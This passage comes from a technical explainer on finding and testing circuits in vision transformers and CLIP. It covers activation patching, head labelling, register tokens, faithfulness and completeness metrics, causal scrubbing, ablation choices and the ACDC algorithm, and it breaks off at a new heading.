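Joseph tried another quick method, which applies the final classifier to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. For a photograph of a cat, the prediction was a dog just before layer 9 and a cat just before layer 10. A commenter was surprised at how poor the earlier layers' predictions were. Joseph replied that early layers may encode information along different directions from the ones the classifier uses. A wrong prediction from an early layer therefore doesn't prove the information is missing.

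Patching takes longer but also finds indirect effects. Testing every head and MLP in a ViT-B takes 156 extra runs for each pair of images. Even then, a small effect doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. In language models, other heads sometimes contribute more when researchers remove an important one.

Researchers can use Prisma, a library that Joseph and collaborators released in 2024, instead of writing their own software for all this. It adapts a popular toolkit for language models to ViTs and CLIP, and can record or change any intermediate value during a run. It also includes direct logit attribution, activation patching and a viewer for attention patterns.

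### One head in a photograph of a cat and a dog

Joseph used Prisma to patch head 4 in layer 11, which flipped the model's answer from tabby cat to Border collie on a photograph containing both animals. Joseph replaced only the weighted average that the head computes for the CLS token. In a ViT-B, this average is a vector of 64 numbers.

The result shows that the model's answer for this photograph depends on what this head adds to the CLS token. Joseph nicknamed the head the "Cat-Dog Decider Head" and thinks it normally pushes the answer from the collie towards the cat.

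A flipped answer is little guide to the size of an effect, however. If the logits were 10.2 for the cat and 9.9 for the collie, a change of 0.4 in their difference would be enough to flip the answer. If they were 14 and 6, the change would have to be more than 8. Calling the head a "decider" may also be an overstatement. A head that compares the two animals would flip the answer, but so would one that only adds evidence for cats while other heads deal with dogs. Someone could distinguish these possibilities by patching the head and measuring each logit separately, and by repeating the experiment on photographs of a cat alone and a dog alone.

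Joseph listed the full circuit as an open problem because most of it was still unknown. Layer 11 is either the last layer or the one before it, depending on whether the count starts at zero, so very little computation follows this head. The head can collect information about a cat's ears only if earlier components have recognised them, and nobody had identified those components or the ones that recognise the collie. Joseph also asked whether the head does the same thing in other photographs with both animals, and what the model stores in a token to the right of the collie, which it may be using as a scratchpad.

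Next, a researcher would patch the link from each earlier head and MLP into this head, keep the links that change the answer, and work out what the components behind them do. They would then repeat the process from those components, working back towards the pixels. It is unclear whether anyone has finished this circuit. In April 2026, Żukowska and colleagues still called it an open question whether researchers could recover faithful circuits of edges from vision models at all, and they used an algorithm to address it.

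### Working out what a head does

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information but not which information it copies. A head that attends to a cat's face might be copying its colour, its shape or the fact that it is a face. To find out, a researcher also has to examine the head's output. This is easier in CLIP than in other ViTs because CLIP places images and sentences in the same vector space, so the researcher can compare the output with sentences even though a ViT has no vocabulary of its own.

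Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm, TextSpan, that describes each head's output in words. They began with 3,498 sentences, most of them general descriptions of images that ChatGPT had written. For each head, the algorithm

1. records what the head adds to the final vector for many images,
2. finds the sentence along whose direction these contributions vary most,
3. removes that direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences, and
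4. repeats the search until it has a set number of sentences.

The researchers then looked for a common theme in each list. For one head the top sentences were "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", which suggests that it deals with shapes. Others seemed to specialise in colours, textures, counting or places, and one in letters, which matters for typographic attacks. The researchers checked the descriptions by looking at which patches contributed to them. For "Photo taken in Paris, France", the relevant patches showed the Eiffel Tower.

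The researchers kept only the part of each head's contribution that lies along the 60 sentences TextSpan chose for it, and replaced everything else in the final vector with averages. Accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%. But TextSpan returns a list for every head, even if the head has no single role, and Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many lists have no clear theme. Some heads may not correspond to any property that people would recognise, the starting sentences may not mention the right property, or several heads may have a clear role only in combination.

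They tested some of the labels on Waterbirds, a set of images that places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Models often misclassify a waterbird as a landbird when it appears on land. The group labelled the heads by hand, removed the direct contributions of every head that seemed to deal with location, and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model performed worst. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

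| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten at random (best of five tries) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads raised accuracy in all three models, so the labels are informative. But the 25-percentage-point gain in ViT-L/14 overstates how informative they are, because removing random heads also raised its accuracy by 10 points. In ViT-B/16, removing random heads gave more than half the gain of removing the location heads.

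This work supplies only part of a full circuit, namely the nodes, roles for some of them and their direct links to the output. It does not show how the heads obtain their information or which heads a particular behaviour uses. Later work made the labelling more automatic. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) labelled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the rest from those examples. It also scored six CLIP models for entanglement. The two large models had lower scores (0.34 and 0.36) than the four Base models (0.44 to 0.54), which suggests that heads in larger models may be easier to tell apart.

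### Joining the parts into a hypothesis

A list of labeled components becomes an explanation only when the researcher says how they work together. Correlations can suggest these links. For example, Joseph mentions a layer 5 neuron that responds to legs and seems to correlate with a layer 6 neuron that responds to feet. But photographs with legs usually contain feet too, so both neurons could be active without either affecting the other. Patching the link between them would show whether the first affects the second.

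Lepori and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with a hypothesis about the whole computation and then looking for evidence of its steps. A program for their simpler task would extract the shape and colour of each object, compare the shapes and the colours, and answer "same" if both match. If CLIP works like this, attention should first stay within each object and then move between the two objects.

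For each head, the group measured how much attention went from an object's patches to anything outside that object, averaged over 1,000 images. In CLIP ViT-B/16, most heads in the first half of the model attended mainly within objects, and this within-object attention peaked at layer 3. Attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6. In the harder task with two pairs, attention within each pair peaked at layer 5 and attention between the pairs followed, which is the order the task seems to require. A model trained from scratch on the simpler task had almost no heads that attended mainly within objects, so the architecture alone doesn't produce this pattern.

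Attention patterns don't show that the model uses the information, so the researchers also intervened on the residual stream. They searched for one set of directions that encodes an object's colour and another that encodes its shape. Then they copied the colour from one image into another and left the shape unchanged. If the objects had differed only in colour, this could change the model's answer to "same". The intervention worked in the early layers but did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards. Critics have argued that this kind of search can find directions the model does not normally use, because it selects directions that make the intervention succeed. Lepori and colleagues ran a control experiment that supported their own interpretation.

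The researchers also replaced the colours or shapes of both objects with vectors that came from no single real object. The model could still compare the objects when the new vectors were sums of real ones, and to some extent when they were blends of them. It failed completely on random vectors. The model had therefore learned more than a list of particular objects, but its comparison did not work on every vector.

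Another experiment shows why finding information inside a model isn't enough to conclude that the model uses it. In the task with two pairs, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the objects' tokens whether a pair was the same, from about layer 5 to the end of the model. The researchers then added the direction for "different" to pairs that were the same. At layer 5 this reliably made the model treat the pair as different, but in later layers it mostly failed. The tokens in those layers still contained the answer, but the model no longer seemed to use it. As expected, adding the "same" direction to same pairs or the "different" direction to different pairs changed nothing.

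Lepori and colleagues then trained new models from scratch with two extra training objectives based on the hypothesis. One rewarded storing shape and colour in separate halves of each token's vector. The other rewarded attention within objects in early layers and between objects in later layers. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and on images with combinations of shape and colour that were missing from training.

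| Task and incentive | Test images | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, none | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects, separate storage | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects, ordered attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs, none | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs, separate storage | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs, ordered attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two pairs, both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so on the harder task the models learned almost nothing without both incentives. This shows that the proposed organisation helps a ViT learn the task, but not that CLIP works that way. The interventions are better evidence of how CLIP works.

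Lepori and colleagues describe the steps of the computation, their order and some of the information that passes between them. A complete circuit would also specify the exact heads and MLPs, which they leave to future work. The work on CLIP's heads has the opposite gap, since it identifies heads but not the steps of the computation.

### Tokens that don't stand for their patch

After layer 6 in Lepori and colleagues' CLIP models, the objects' patches attended almost entirely to patches of empty background. The group suggests that the model was using those background tokens as working space. This makes it harder to interpret heads from their attention, because a head that attends to a patch of sky may be using information unrelated to the sky.

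Other researchers had already noticed such tokens because some have unusually high norms, meaning their vectors are much longer than the rest. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts a token as an outlier if its norm is in the top 2% for its model. This cutoff finds outliers in every model, so it is also necessary to check whether their norms are clearly separated from those of other tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) trained ViTs with a few extra empty tokens, called registers, and found that the outliers disappeared from the image patches in three kinds of model.

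Jiang and Dravid (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm outliers in several models, including CLIP and DINOv2, to a small set of neurons. They then added one empty token to models trained without registers and moved the activity of these neurons onto it. The attention maps became cleaner, and the models did better on several visual tasks, with results comparable to those of models trained with registers.

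Moving the neurons' activity moved the high norms with it, which is strong evidence that the neurons cause them. The analysis identifies a few nodes, their role and one consequence, the irregular attention. A complete circuit would also need to include what activates these neurons on some patches and not others, and which later components use the contents of the outlier tokens. Joseph lists related questions as open, including whether some heads specialise in attending to registers. The usual logit difference can't measure the high norms directly, because they occur inside the model and not in its output.

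### Deciding when to stop

Bayat Makou and colleagues say that researchers revise their hypothesis until they reach a stable, minimal set of components. At that point, adding another component barely improves the explanation, and removing one makes it clearly worse. The researcher should also be able to predict the result of an intervention before running it. Stopping too early leaves some of the behaviour unexplained, while continuing too long adds components that help with almost any image and aren't specific to the behaviour. Formal tests of a finished circuit measure both problems.

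How far back to trace a circuit is partly the researcher's choice. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 goes back to the pixels, but an explanation of how a ViT recognises zebras could reasonably start from tokens that already represent stripes, as long as the researcher says so. Published papers usually present only the final interpretation, so readers can't see how many other hypotheses the researchers tried, or whether they stopped because the explanation was complete or because it looked convincing.

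None of these ViT analyses gives a complete list of nodes, edges and roles for one behaviour. A less well-known study may have done so, perhaps on a small model. Joseph suggested looking for circuits in ViTs with one to four layers, or in models that recognise handwritten digits, where it would be more practical to check every component. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) includes work on individual components in its survey of circuit research, so by that standard all of these analyses count as circuit research, even though none presents a complete circuit.

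### Writing attention weights by hand

The clearest hand-written example for images comes from Cordonnier and colleagues, who worked out how to make attention perform a convolution. The idea is to use one head for each cell of the kernel and have each head look at a fixed distance and direction from the current pixel. If δ is the position of another pixel relative to the current one, head h can give it the score

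$$s_h(\delta) = -\alpha_h \,\|\delta - \Delta_h\|^2,$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the position the head should look at and $\alpha_h$ sets how sharply it focuses there. The score is highest at $\Delta_h$ and does not depend on what the image shows. Away from the edges of the image, the chosen pixel receives about 32% of the attention when $\alpha_h$ is 1, 97% when it is 5 and almost all of it when it is 10. The head's output-value matrix then applies the weights from its cell of the kernel, and adding up the heads gives the convolution. InceptionV1's curve detectors, with kernels of five by five, would need 25 heads.

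That calculation treats every pixel as a token. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) works out the number of heads for patches. For a kernel K pixels wide and patches P pixels wide, it is

$$N_H = \left(2\left\lceil \frac{K-1}{2P} \right\rceil + 1\right)^2,$$

and the paper proves that no smaller number is enough. When the kernel reaches no further than one patch in any direction, nine heads suffice, one for the patch itself and one for each of its eight neighbours. With 16-pixel patches, this covers kernels up to 33 pixels wide. A ViT-B has 12 heads in each layer, so the number of heads wouldn't prevent it from performing a convolution. The proof does assume that the model represents positions relative to one another, whereas an ordinary ViT adds a fixed position vector to each token.

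Researchers have mostly used these weights to build better models. *ConViT* (2021) describes a transformer whose first ten layers can start as convolutions before training changes them, and *Transformed CNNs* (2021) converts the layers of an already trained convolutional network into attention. Since Olah's hand-written curve detectors are convolutions, researchers should be able to write them into attention layers too. The resulting model, like one compiled with Tracr, would contain a circuit known in advance.

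## Testing a handcrafted circuit against the model

Unlike a model compiled with Tracr, a trained ViT has no known correct circuit to compare against. To check a circuit they found by hand, researchers have to predict how the model will behave under an intervention and then run the intervention. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) judged their GPT-2 circuit by whether it performs the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contains every node the model uses for the task (completeness), and contains no irrelevant nodes (minimality).

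### Keeping only the circuit, then removing it

The faithfulness test leaves the circuit working and replaces everything else, for example with values from a corrupted image. Let m be the model's score on the behaviour, such as how far the zebra logit lies above the average logit of all classes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the formula

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

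where C is the circuit and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. If the replacements come from a corrupted image, the empty circuit gives the model's ordinary output for that image.

Suppose the full model scores 8.0 on zebra photographs, the circuit alone scores 6.6, and the empty circuit scores 1.0. Then f(C) = (6.6 − 1.0)/(8.0 − 1.0) = 0.80, so the circuit preserves 80% of the increase in score due to the zebra. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's score by the full model's without subtracting a baseline, which would give 83% here. If the savannah in the background were enough to raise the baseline to 5.0 without any zebra, their ratio would still be 83%, but f(C) would fall to (6.6 − 5.0)/(8.0 − 5.0) = 0.53.

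A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.80 may still be large, since the full model always scores 1. Its parts also may not do what the researcher thinks they do. The score can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in a small language model with a faithfulness of 3.48. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 and speculated that they keep the model from being too confident. The residual replacement study caps scores at 1, which keeps overshoots from inflating the average but also makes them look like perfect matches.

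To measure completeness, the researcher removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the score is now 2.4, the same formula gives (2.4 − 1.0)/7.0 = 0.20. A lower value means a more complete circuit, though some papers report 1 minus the result so that higher is better. The two figures here, 0.80 and 0.20, add up to 1 only by coincidence. If the model had two independent ways of recognising a zebra and the circuit contained one of them, both figures could be 0.90. If recognition required two parts together and the circuit contained only one, both could be close to zero.

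A low score after a circuit is removed does not by itself show that the circuit produces the behaviour, because removing other neurons can also lower the score. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the residual replacement study found that removing randomly chosen neurons eliminated 81% of the behaviour, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, while removing neurons selected by a simple algorithm eliminated 95%. On their own, the selected neurons preserved only 23% of the behaviour, slightly less than the 25% preserved by random ones, so the removal test alone would have made the circuit seem much better than it was.

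### Backup components

The 0.20 that remains after removing the circuit may come from components that the model ordinarily uses but the circuit omits, or from other components that took over after the removal. Wang and colleagues saw the second happen in GPT-2. When they removed the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, began copying it instead.

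A researcher can look for backups by measuring how much each remaining head adds directly to the zebra logit before and after the removal. If one head's contribution rises from 0.1 to 1.2, that head supplies most of the 1.4 points that survived, although it contributes almost nothing in an ordinary run. It belongs in the circuit if the circuit is meant to cover everything in the model that can recognise zebras, but not if it is meant to explain only how the model ordinarily does so. Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their circuit.

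A stricter completeness test damages the circuit and the full model in the same way. For a group of components K inside the circuit, the difference

$$\big|\, m(C \setminus K) - m(\text{full} \setminus K) \,\big|$$

should be small. Suppose K contains the main heads, and that without them the circuit scores 1.5 and the full model 5.0. The gap of 3.5 reveals that the model has a backup that the circuit lacks, even if the circuit did well in the faithfulness test. A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million such groups, so researchers can test only some of them. Wang and colleagues' circuit did much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest of their tests.

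### Dropping each part in turn

To test minimality, the researcher removes one part of the circuit at a time and leaves the rest working. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure the effect of removing an edge e as

$$\delta(e, C) = \text{average over inputs } x \text{ of } \big|\, m(C, x) - m(C_{-e}, x) \,\big|,$$

where $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without that edge. The effect is rarely exactly zero, so they need to know how large a change an irrelevant edge would cause. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, record the change and repeat this at least a thousand times. If removing one of the circuit's own edges doesn't usually matter more than removing these random additions, they consider it unnecessary.

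Redundancy makes it harder to tell which parts a circuit needs. If two heads carry the same evidence, removing either one might lower the circuit's score only from 6.6 to 6.5, while removing both lowers it to 2.9. A researcher who tested each head separately and then deleted every part with a small effect would remove both, so the remaining parts have to be retested after each deletion.

Shi and colleagues gradually removed edges from two hand-found circuits in GPT-2 small. One was Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the first circuit and about half from the second with little effect on faithfulness, so both contained many edges that their tasks did not need.

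### Checking the links

A circuit is also a set of claims about which parts affect which others. In the toy zebra model, the MLP M1 signals stripes and head C carries that signal to the CLS token. To test this link, a researcher would change only what M1 sends to C and check whether C's attention moves away from the striped patches. Wang and colleagues used this approach to find what controls the heads that copy the right name. They changed each earlier head's contribution to the queries that determine where those heads attend, and found four earlier heads whose contributions mattered.

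The residual replacement study scores all the links in a circuit together. It removes the circuit's features in one layer and measures the proportional drop in the circuit's features in later layers. In the ImageNet ViT, the average drop was 55%, against 36% for randomly chosen features. Since random features also have a large effect, only the difference of 19 percentage points is evidence for the selected ones. The test can't confirm any particular link, because it removes all the selected features in a layer at once. It is also not designed to test whether one feature suppresses another.

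### Random circuits of the same size

All of these figures need a comparison with random circuits. Edges picked at random may not form a complete path from the image to the logits, and a circuit without one would score close to zero, so almost any candidate would beat it. Shi and colleagues avoid this by joining random paths from input to output until the circuit has the required number of edges. They draw 100 random circuits and test whether the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of all the circuits they could have drawn. To establish this at the usual 5% significance level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

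Comparing a circuit with random sets of edges is just as important when researchers use the circuit to change a model's behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues tested CLIP on a benchmark that inserts words such as the names of weapons into image captions. The original model matched harmless photographs to these captions 11.7% of the time. Weakening the signals along circuits for rifles and revolvers lowered this to about 5%, but weakening random edge sets of the same size lowered it to about 9%. Roughly 40% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on having found the right edges.

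### New images

If a researcher tests a circuit on the same 128 photographs used to select its components, the result may only show how well the circuit fits those photographs. The simplest precaution is to set some photographs aside before the search begins. The choice of photographs can also affect which circuit is found. Żukowska and colleagues ran their algorithm 20 times for each class, using different samples of 128 photographs. Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60 to 80% of the edges that appeared in either one, and about a third of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. The circuits became more consistent as the sample grew from 8 photographs to 128. A researcher who chooses components by hand faces the same problem and is unlikely to repeat the search 20 times.

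*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether automatically selected circuits for Wang and colleagues' task work on new inputs, which is a separate question from whether the same edges are found again. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. It contained only 5% of the model's edges and did poorly even on the sentences used to find it. A circuit found on sentences with filler did better on the plain two-person sentences (0.33) than on sentences with filler (0.18), so some sentences may be harder for any small circuit.

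More photographs of zebras on savannah would test whether the zebra circuit's first result was luck, while images of zebras in snow, zebra foals and line drawings would test how far the explanation extends. The score for each image is also useful, because an average of 0.80 could mean 0.80 on every photograph, or 1.5 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest.

### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits in language models. Two were compiled with Tracr, and researchers found the other four in trained models. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still vary with the full model's across inputs.

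| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next argument in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits found by hand that passed at least one of the three tests come from very small transformers, while the two that failed all three come from GPT-2 small. Both GPT-2 circuits were still more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges.

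The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model and ignores by how much. A zebra circuit that scored 7.9 on every photograph where the full model scored 8.0 would fail, despite a faithfulness of 0.99. A circuit that scored far too high on half the photographs and far too low on the rest would pass. Both this test and the independence test pass a circuit unless the data reveal a problem, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault.

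### Testing what the parts do

A circuit can pass every test so far even if the explanation of what its parts do is wrong. Removing head C shows that the model relies on it, but the head might be detecting stripes, black-and-white contrast or the outline of a four-legged animal. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment whose result depends on which one is correct.

Wang and colleagues tested the three heads that they believed copy names. They took the vector for a name from an early point in the model, passed it through each head's output-value matrix as if the head had attended to that name alone, and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names, though it doesn't test whether they attend to the right name.

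Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. The idea is that if a component carries only one piece of information, then its output on any other input with the same information should do just as well. If M1 tells head C only that stripes are present, the signal could come from a photograph of a striped deckchair. To scrub the zebra circuit, a researcher would

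1. run the model on a zebra photograph,
2. replace what M1 sends to head C with what it sends for another image with stripes,
3. replace the input that M1 receives from head A with values from a third image that has the same pattern of light and dark,
4. replace everything outside the circuit with values from unrelated images, and
5. repeat this with many different images and average the score.

The circuit alone scored 6.6. If the scrubbed model scores 6.2, the explanation accounts for nearly everything the circuit does. If it scores 2.0, the circuit may contain the right parts, but "stripes" is the wrong description of the information passed between them. For example, head C might depend on the narrow black and white stripes of a zebra, so the stripes of a deckchair would not work in their place.

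A vague explanation can pass the test too easily. If the researcher claimed only that M1 carries "everything about the image", no other image would qualify as a replacement, so the test would change nothing inside the circuit. A good score is therefore strong evidence only if the explanation allows many replacements.

Images add a difficulty because the stripes may be in different places from one image to the next. If head C's attention pattern comes from one striped image and the information it copies comes from another, it may copy from a patch of sky. The researcher has to take both from the same image or include position in the explanation. In its full form, the method also takes a lot of computation, because it treats every route through the model separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes that the number of routes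 grows exponentially with the number of layers. If a signal can pass through one head or none in each layer and then through the MLP or around it, a ViT-B has about 95 quadrillion routes, so a researcher would have to combine most of them.

Another option is to replace a component with a hand-written version. For M1, this could be a short program that measures how much light and dark alternate in each patch and adds a matching amount of the "stripes" direction to that patch's token. Suppose the circuit scores 6.6 with M1, 1.5 without it and 6.0 with the program in its place. The program then restores 4.5 of the 5.1 points that M1 provides, or 88%. Researchers can test whether a hand-written curve detector responds like the original by showing both the same curves. Putting the hand-written part inside the model also tests whether later layers can use its output.

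This test needs a control, because later layers may need only a typical signal from M1, not an accurate one. The researcher can run the program on one photograph and insert its output into the model's run on another. If the score is still close to 6.0, the original test did not check the description of M1. The researcher also has to write the program before seeing the results, because adjusting it until the model works again is closer to training a new component than to testing an explanation.

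### Removing the zebra from the picture

Nearly all these tests require the researcher to remove evidence for the behaviour, which is harder with images than with text. Wang and colleagues could replace the names in a sentence with three unrelated names without changing the grammar. Removing a zebra from an image means changing many patches, erasing its shadow and filling in whatever was behind it. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about models that combine images and text, Rudman attributes the shortage of this kind of research to a lack of effective ways to corrupt images.

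| Method | What it does | Main problem with images |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Sets a component's output to zero | Also removes information that every image needs |
| Averaging | Uses the component's average output over many images | The average may still contain evidence for the behaviour |
| Noise | Adds random values to the pixels or token vectors | Weak noise leaves the zebra visible, and strong noise looks like no photograph |
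| Matched pair | Uses a second image that differs in one meaningful way | Finds only what distinguishes the two images |
| Segmentation and inpainting | Cuts out the object and fills the hole | Keeps the background and may leave traces |

Wang and colleagues first set components' outputs to zero and got noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They then replaced the outputs with averages over sentences from outside the task. The task's own sentences all repeat a name, so their average would have kept that information, which helps with the task. An average over zebra photographs would have the same problem, because it would preserve the evidence for a zebra that the photographs share. An average over similar scenes without zebras would be better.

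Averaging has another limitation in a ViT. Wang and colleagues computed a separate average for each sentence template, so a verb's position always held a verb. Photographs have no templates, so the average for the middle patch mixes animals, sky, grass and faces, and may not resemble the vector for any real patch.

Matched pairs avoid unnatural averages. Rudman's NOTICE method creates such pairs for models that process images and text by replacing an image with one that is similar in meaning except for the detail under study. Rudman's VisualCounterfact dataset changes a single property of an object, such as turning a yellow banana purple. An equivalent edit would give the zebra a plain brown coat. Patching between the two images would test the role of stripes specifically, whereas removing the whole animal also removes its legs, mane and outline.

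Żukowska and colleagues took their inpainted photographs from ForAug, a dataset based on ImageNet. Because the background is almost the same with and without the object, a connection that carries only background information barely changes between the two runs, and the algorithm drops it. The group sees this as an advantage because the circuits then describe how the model recognises the object. But if a ViT identifies zebras partly from the savannah, the circuit will omit that part of the computation. The faithfulness test won't reveal the omission, because the replacement values still supply the savannah information to every candidate circuit.

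The choice of ablation method can determine whether a connection belongs to a circuit. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a Tracr model that calculates the proportion of preceding characters that are x's. One of its connections carries only character positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing this signal with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection appears unnecessary, but setting it to zero removes the position information and the model fails. Earlier work tested automatic methods that used values from other inputs but scored them against the circuit needed under zeroing, and all of them appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the automatic methods and the reference circuit, and made all the methods work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

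A ViT adds the same position vectors to every image, so this problem should apply directly. A head that attends to the corners of the image regardless of their content could look essential under zeroing and irrelevant under inpainting. Both results are valid, so the researcher has to decide whether using patch positions is part of the behaviour.

In both GPT-2 circuits, Shi and colleagues found that removing only the circuit did more damage than replacing everything in the model when they used values from corrupted inputs, but not when they used zeros. Replacing everything with values from the corrupted image gives the model's normal answer for that image, whereas removing only the circuit makes the model combine signals from two images, and the result can be worse than either. In the zebra example, the score might drop to −0.4, below the empty circuit's 1.0, for a completeness value of −0.20.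 Shi and colleagues concluded that the removal test isn't enough by itself to judge a circuit.

### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in any such test:

- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to replace nodes, edges or entire paths
- what values to use as replacements
- whether to replace them at every token or only at some
- whether to start from the clean input or the corrupted one
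- whether to replace the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had made the same choices.

Some of these choices change what the score measures. Running the model on a clean image and corrupting everything outside the circuit forces the zebra evidence to travel through the circuit. Running it on a corrupted image and restoring the circuit's components does not, because the restored signals can leave the circuit and reach the logits by other routes.

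Miller and colleagues then tested Wang and colleagues' circuit again. The original method had given a faithfulness of 87%. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and the median was well over 100% at the token positions that Wang and colleagues specified. This is awkward because their explanation describes the edges at those positions. Using values from individual corrupted sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing components at every position. Averaging over more sentences raised it.

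The result also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 10 on one photograph and 1 on another, and the circuit has 8 and 2. Averaging first gives 5 out of 5.5, or 91%. Calculating a percentage for each photograph first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. In the real data, a few sentences had percentages in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Even without these outliers, the percentages varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples.

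Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect in language models when they compared two ways of running a circuit made of edges. The first keeps only the selected edges. The second, which they say most studies use, keeps every outgoing edge of any component that sends a signal along a selected edge. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can look nearly perfect because of edges that were never selected.

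These measurements come from language models, and their size may differ in a ViT, but researchers face the same choices. The two studies of ViT circuits chose differently. The residual replacement study replaces features with their median value over a dataset, measures logits and averages over many circuit sizes. Żukowska and colleagues replace edges with values from inpainted photographs and measure accuracy. If the zebra's score falls from 8.0 to 4.5 but zebra remains the top class, accuracy is still 100%, while the formula gives a faithfulness of 0.50. We therefore can't tell which circuit is better from a score of 94% in one study and 80% in the other. To compare a handcrafted circuit with an automatic one, researchers would have to run the same test on both, using the same images.

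## Automatic discovery by removing connections

The faithfulness test runs a candidate set of edges on the clean image and gives every other edge its value from the corrupted image. An algorithm can use the same procedure to choose the edges. It starts with the whole model as its circuit and removes edges as long as the output barely changes.

### ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* presents ACDC as a way to automate one step of the manual procedure, the long series of patching experiments. People still choose the behaviour, the inputs and the units beforehand, and work out what the nodes do afterwards. Given a graph, pairs of clean and corrupted inputs and a threshold τ, the algorithm

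1. runs the model on the corrupted inputs and stores every node's output,
2. starts at the logits and works back through the nodes towards the input,
3. takes each node's incoming edges one at a time and replaces what the edge carries with its corrupted value, and
4. deletes the edge for good if the output barely changes, or restores it if not.

If G is the full model, H is what remains of the circuit and $H_{-e}$ is the same circuit without edge e, the algorithm deletes e when

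$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{-e}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, and is zero only if they are identical. All earlier deletions stay in place during each test, so an edge that did not matter in the full model can become essential later in the search.

In the toy zebra model with 26 edges, ACDC would start with the seven edges that enter the logits. Corrupting the edge from head C sharply lowers the zebra logit, so ACDC keeps that edge and removes the other six. The MLP M2 and head D then have no route to the output, so ACDC removes their ten incoming edges without testing them. It keeps only the edge from M1 among the four into C, and only the edge from head A among the three into M1. Head B also has no remaining route to the output, so ACDC removes its incoming edge without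 a test. It then tests and keeps the edge from the input to A. After 15 tests, ACDC has found the four edges of the circuit.

ACDC's results on trained models depend heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues recommend the KL divergence because it counts any departure from the full model, whereas a circuit can score higher on a measure such as the logit difference by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely. On Wang and colleagues' task, ACDC with the logit difference never recovered the heads of this kind in the hand-found circuit. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads outside that circuit.

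The group also checked whether the algorithm would find a circuit where none exists. They scrambled some of the weights of a small trained language model, which destroyed the behaviour, and searched again for a circuit that matched the original model. Circuits from the scrambled model matched the original much less closely than circuits from the original itself. Two rival algorithms could partly fit the scrambled model when the group used zeros as replacement values.

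### Counting the edges

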